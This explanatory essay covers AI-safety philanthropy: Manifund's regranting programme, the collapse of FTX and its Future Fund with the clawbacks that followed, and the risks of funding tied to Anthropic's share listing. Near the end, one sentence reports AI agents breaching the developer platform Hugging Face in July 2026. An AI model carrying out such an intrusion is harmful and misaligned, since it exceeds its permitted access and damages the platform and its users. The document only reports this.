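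Because the list of regrantors was public, outsiders could question it immediately, which they couldn't have done with a private list. A commenter on the launch post noticed that Chen's wife, Rachel Weinberg, was a regrantor with a budget of $50,000, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen answered that Weinberg was building the site and that they both had budgets so that they could test it themselves. The commenter was partly satisfied but still found this a little odd.

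Joel Becker, another early regrantor, expected his large professional network to be his main advantage. Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* reports that it hardly mattered. Only one of his eight grants came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He suspected that his contacts weren't in the habit of looking for new projects, and that a share of a $50,000 budget was too little for the best ideas, such as getting a talented person to start an organisation. He also worried that each regrantor would soon run out of good leads, so early grants would make regranting look better than it is.

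The biggest success among Manifund's early grants is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors, including Weinberg, gave the founders $143,000 in 2023, the first money they received for their research. The main donor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored one of the founders. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) treats the original grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That notional value exceeds the $5.2 million that Manifund had budgeted for regranting since it began.

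The calculation assumes that the size of a later grant measures how much good a project does. It also leaves out what would have happened without the regrant. Richardson (2025), in the Manifund review *What makes a good "regrant"?*, thought Timaeus would probably have found its other funding anyway, and that the regrant let it start several months sooner.

A much smaller grant makes a better case for regranting. In October 2023, Becker gave $7,200 to Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness. Long hadn't written an application, so no grantmaker could have found his project by reviewing applications. He needed little more than a desk and access to AI models, and was unsure whether he should ask even for those. The grant let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has evaluated the welfare of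 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

Other regrants went to work that funders knew about and avoided. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was running on $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it slightly more than that. It already had 26,000 subscribers, so it was easy to find, but Becker thought philanthropists were scared of the subject. It now has five full-time staff. Manifund chose all these examples from more than 300 grants because they had turned out well, so they illustrate what regranting can find but don't measure how often it succeeds.

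Richardson also described three grants that suited the programme less well. Aschenbrenner, by then a Manifund regrantor, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that already had large funders, for a test of AI abilities whose details were confidential. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication run by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on managing the risks of AI. Richardson thought SaferAI might be growing too fast, but Gleave defended the grant because the organisation could not take money from Open Philanthropy. Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large, to come from a single busy regrantor and to go to organisations that already had plenty of money.

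The 2025 round followed both patterns. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants totaling $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026, averaging about $14,000. Many were for travel, short research projects and other things too small for a foundation to bother with. By comparison, Manifund (2026) counts 189 grants worth $324 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025. But Manifund's regrantors also gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that Hubinger's colleague Ethan Perez already credited with influencing his work. Another $135,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and had received $2 million from the Future Fund's own staff in 2022. One of the donors, Marius Hobbhahn, admitted that he had meant to fund other things with his budget. Others argued that Lightcone struggled to raise money from the usual sources. Funders already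 knew about Lightcone, but it may still have needed the regrantors' money.

That kind of independence depends on the funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, started a similar scheme in 2022, typically giving each regrantor $200,000 to distribute. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the fund's grantmaking process, told Chen in a 2026 conversation that its managers had blocked all regrants to advocacy organisations. He estimated that this had delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups. The Future Fund's screening gave its staff the same power. They reported finding few regrants that looked harmful, but admitted that their caution might have made them miss some good ones.

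Manifund wants to raise at least $2 million, and ideally $5 million, for its 2026 round. It expects a lot of the money to come from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Why self-fund your regranting* invites people with $50,000 or more to regrant their own money while Manifund handles the contracts and payments. Manifund also wants to give bigger budgets to people whose earlier choices turned out well. *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) names several dozen candidates, including Becker, Long and Aschenbrenner.

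## What did the collapse of FTX show about this way of giving?

The Future Fund's staff had planned to review the regranting programme in October 2022. By mid-November, the fund had no staff or money. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Ramakrishnan, MacAskill and their colleague Avital Balwit resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders. They also said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, and offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity.

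Prosecutors alleged that since 2019 Bankman-Fried had spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. Much of it covered trading at Alameda Research, the cryptocurrency firm he had started in 2017, and some went to charity. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### Unpaid promises and returned grants

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published before the trial, reported that the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months. In June, the fund had put its own total at $132 million. TIME's figure does not separate payments from promises, so it can't show how much grantees lost, and there seems to be no public tally of those who went unpaid. Some grantees were academics, and Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) reported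 that the collapse threatened philosophy projects on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects.

The bankruptcy estate, which collects what it can for a failed company's creditors, could demand money back from grantees who had already received it. Such a demand is called a clawback.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, decided within weeks of the collapse to give up its $1.25 million FTX grant. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explains that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the law. ARC set the money aside and had returned it by 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The decision was easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fund it. It thought the question was harder for groups that had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. The blogger who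 wrote *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* on Aceso Under Glass had received $33,000 that summer, had spent four-fifths of it by November, and wanted to hand over only what was left.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, made the movement's largest repayment on record. *EV updates* reports that it settled for $26,786,503, everything its British and American arms had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that in 2023 the FTX estate was considering whether it could recover $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety.

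By May 2024, the FTX estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Molly's *FTX Examiner Report* (2024), a forum post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, cites this figure from an independent examiner's review. The figure covers donations from the whole FTX group. If it includes the Effective Ventures settlement, that charity paid more than a third of the total.

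The estate's lawyers thought the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. According to a comment under *habryka's Quick takes*, the court papers on Effective Ventures' American settlement similarly described suing its many smaller re-grantees as uneconomical. Yet Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

The time limit for new American claims expired in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advised grantees that they should now be safe if the estate had not sued them or agreed an extension with them, although grantees in other countries might still face claims there. So even people who never repaid anything could have spent two years wondering whether they would have to.

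### One source of money

Bankman-Fried was the fund's main donor, and the other major donors worked for his companies. He reportedly lost about 95 per cent of his wealth in the week of the collapse. The regranting programme had let more people decide which projects to fund, but all of their budgets depended on the same few donors.

A defender could point out that most foundations begin with one fortune. Open Philanthropy had depended mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna for years without a comparable disaster. The fund could have lowered the risk by asking Bankman-Fried for several years of grant money in advance and holding it in safer assets. It evidently had no reserve large enough to cover its promises.

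A reserve would have helped if cryptocurrency prices had simply fallen, but it would have helped much less against fraud, since the estate could have pursued the reserve too. The criticism is therefore mainly about the source of the money. An open call or a regranting programme works the same way whoever pays for it, and Manifund has since run a regranting programme with many donors. But the fund's managers were responsible for how much they promised based on one man's wealth.

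### Warnings about the donor

In May 2022, Beckstead answered critics in a post that listed five checks a typical grant went through, all of which concerned the recipient. The post was about grantmaking, so someone may have checked Bankman-Fried even though it didn't mention donors. However, some people had already raised serious concerns about him.

TIME traced these to the first months of Alameda. In April 2018, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. In their planning document, they accused him of gross negligence and misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

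One of the four was Tara Mac Aulay, Alameda's co-founder and a former chief executive of CEA. Four people who knew of the discussions told TIME that she and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The warnings were about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his taking sole ownership of the firm after promising otherwise, and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. The emails TIME describes are about MacAskill, so the claims about what Beckstead was told seem to rest mainly on these people's accounts. Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions because an independent investigation was under way.

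Nobody told TIME that Beckstead or the others knew of any crime. The people who gave the warnings said they had not foreseen fraud on this scale, and prosecutors say it began in 2019, after the first warnings. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at CEA, and dismissed the dispute as one person's word against another's. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, thought this made no sense when so many of her colleagues had left over the same concerns.

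Former employees did not entirely agree about what had happened. In the comments under the resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda, wrote that the basic facts of the dispute had circulated widely among the movement's leaders and had reached some of the Future Fund's team. One person who had left Alameda in 2018 replied that there was "no elaborate conspiracy", and that anybody who had heard Bankman-Fried on a podcast could tell his appetite for risk was enormous. Another former employee objected that risk was not the main problem, saying Bankman-Fried had shown a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards and believed that rules did not apply to him.

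A foundation needs a reserve if its donor takes big gambles openly, because he may go broke, but if his former colleagues say he lies and keeps poor accounts, someone outside needs to check him before anyone spends his money. A foundation run by the donor's own employees is badly placed to do that. Beckstead might have made such a check and still found nothing, since professional investors also failed to discover the fraud. There is no public record of what he did with the warnings.

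The law firm Mintz finished its investigation for Effective Ventures in September 2023. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing tens of thousands of messages and documents, it found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including its trustees and project leaders, had known of the fraud. The charity published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, and accepted that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. TIME had not accused leaders of knowing about the fraud, and the finding does not settle how they responded to the warnings they did receive.

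This criticism is about the choice of donor and the people who made that choice. It has very little bearing on whether regrantors picked good projects. Effective Ventures has since tightened its checks on donors.

### Plans built on the promises

The fund wanted people to change their lives quickly. Braden Leach, for example, had turned down a law firm, relying on a grant the fund had approved within a day. Someone deciding that fast can't investigate the donor's finances and has to assume the fund already has.

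Organisations also took on costs that they could not easily cut. Lightcone Infrastructure had spent or committed its FTX money, partly on a renovation, by the time FTX went bankrupt. It had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. ARC had other donors and had not spent most of its grant, so it had a much easier time.

In the fund's defence, almost every new project depends on a grant that may not be renewed, and people who take only secure jobs rarely start new projects. The fund had also advised applicants to start small and grow once a project was working. Beckstead and his colleagues had no more reason than their grantees to expect the money to disappear within a week, unless the earlier warnings should have made them more cautious.

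Here the criticism does apply to the methods, because fast approval and encouragement to go full time moved risk from the funder to the grantee. A fund can still approve grants quickly and reduce that risk by paying each grant in full at the start, holding enough cash to cover what it has promised, or including a few months' pay for winding down. These measures would have protected grantees from an ordinary loss of funding, but not fully from a fraudulent donor, because of clawbacks.

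### A small circle

Many of the same people were involved in Bankman-Fried's business and in the movement that received his money. MacAskill met him in 2013 and persuaded him to earn to give. Alameda's early backers, Luke Ding and Jaan Tallinn, were also influential donors in the movement. Ding invested $6 million in Alameda, and Tallinn lent it $110 million in cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried sat on CEA's board until 2019.

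The grants show the same pattern. TIME calculated that roughly $33 million, about a fifth of the fund's money, went to CEA, Longview Philanthropy and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, all connected to MacAskill, who was on the fund's team. Beckstead's grants to CEA from EA Funds had raised the same problem in 2018.

These overlaps make it harder for people to raise criticism. An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for one of its organisations later. The overlaps don't show that the grants were bad, however. Experienced people in a small field sit on each other's boards, and a funder who avoided all of them would lose much of the available expertise.

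The collapse makes the fund's newer methods, the open call and regranting, look better than its traditional one, in which staff chose the grants themselves, including the large ones to CEA and Longview. Wider use of the newer methods would have spread the grants more evenly, but it would not have given anyone more power to question the donor.

Effective Ventures responded by announcing in 2023 that CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and its other projects would become separate organisations with their own boards over the next year or two. It did so because the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of centralisation much clearer. Separate boards limit how far one organisation's legal trouble can spread, though they help less if the same few people sit on them.

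### What Beckstead has done since

Beckstead joined the FTX Foundation as chief executive in November 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead* page, so he spent about a year there. He has since worked in AI policy, consulting on AI safety and governance projects and serving as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. By February 2025 he had co-founded the Secure AI Project, where he is chief executive. It develops and promotes policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. This resembles the AI strategy work that he said in 2017 was very short of people.

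He does not appear to have published a reassessment of the Future Fund's strategy. The resignation letter expressed regret for what happened to grantees but did not discuss whether the fund should have grown so quickly or relied so heavily on one donor. Legal risk may explain some of his silence. Molly warned people commenting on the bankruptcy to assume that FTX's lawyers would read what they wrote. That reason has weakened, because the American time limit has passed and the investigation he cited to TIME ended more than three years ago. His career suggests he still considers AI a priority, but it doesn't show what he now thinks of open calls, regranting or $100 million targets.

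### Money that depends on AI shares

Funders of AI safety again expect a large amount of money from a new and volatile industry. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the main organisations likely to help such donors spend their money.

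| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 | over $1 billion |
| Part of that from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna | over $200 million |
| Coefficient Giving's expected grants in 2026 | $2 billion |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges, at the listing price | $112 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company's shares) | about $75 billion at the listing valuation |
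| Expected giving from AI wealth, all causes | about $40 billion a year |

The 2025 total comes from *2025 Letter from the CEO* by Berger (2026), Coefficient's chief executive. Tuna gave the figure for other donors in an interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. Roughly four-fifths of the foundation's money therefore still came from one couple, even after it started looking for more donors. The $40 billion is Berger's reading of a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The model assumes that donors spend 10 per cent of their assets a year, he told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Much of the $40 billion would go to causes such as global health and animal welfare.

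None of this is cash yet. If Anthropic's share price halved, the founders' pledges would be worth $56 billion, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. Some charities are preparing anyway, including GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households and has secured investment to supply many more recipients with the mobile phones they need. Like the Future Fund's grantees, though more modestly, it is counting on money that may not arrive.

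*Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) and Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) mention FTX mainly to say that the movement is still recovering from it. A fall in Anthropic's share price would mean smaller grants in future but, unlike FTX's fraud, would not in itself give anyone a claim on grants already paid. The risk of depending on one source of money does carry over. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and that he expected medium-sized donors to matter more.

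Having thousands of donors helps less if they all own the same shares. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. It cites Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after AI agents breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from a Facebook fortune, so the argument applies more to Coefficient's future growth than to Redwood's existing grant. But an AI accident could lower share prices when outside investigators are most needed.

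The money may also arrive too quickly. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts more money than anyone can currently absorb, enough to fund the equivalent of 100 GiveWells. Beckstead was already short of people to fund in 2017, when Open Philanthropy was far smaller.

A more serious objection, made in the forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, is that safety groups funded by Anthropic wealth will find it harder to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if the company behaves well and nobody pressures them. Groups whose research fits Anthropic's plans would attract money, while those that want the company to slow down or stop, such as PauseAI, would get little. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

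Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies themselves. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes one motive for going easy on the company, but another remains because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.
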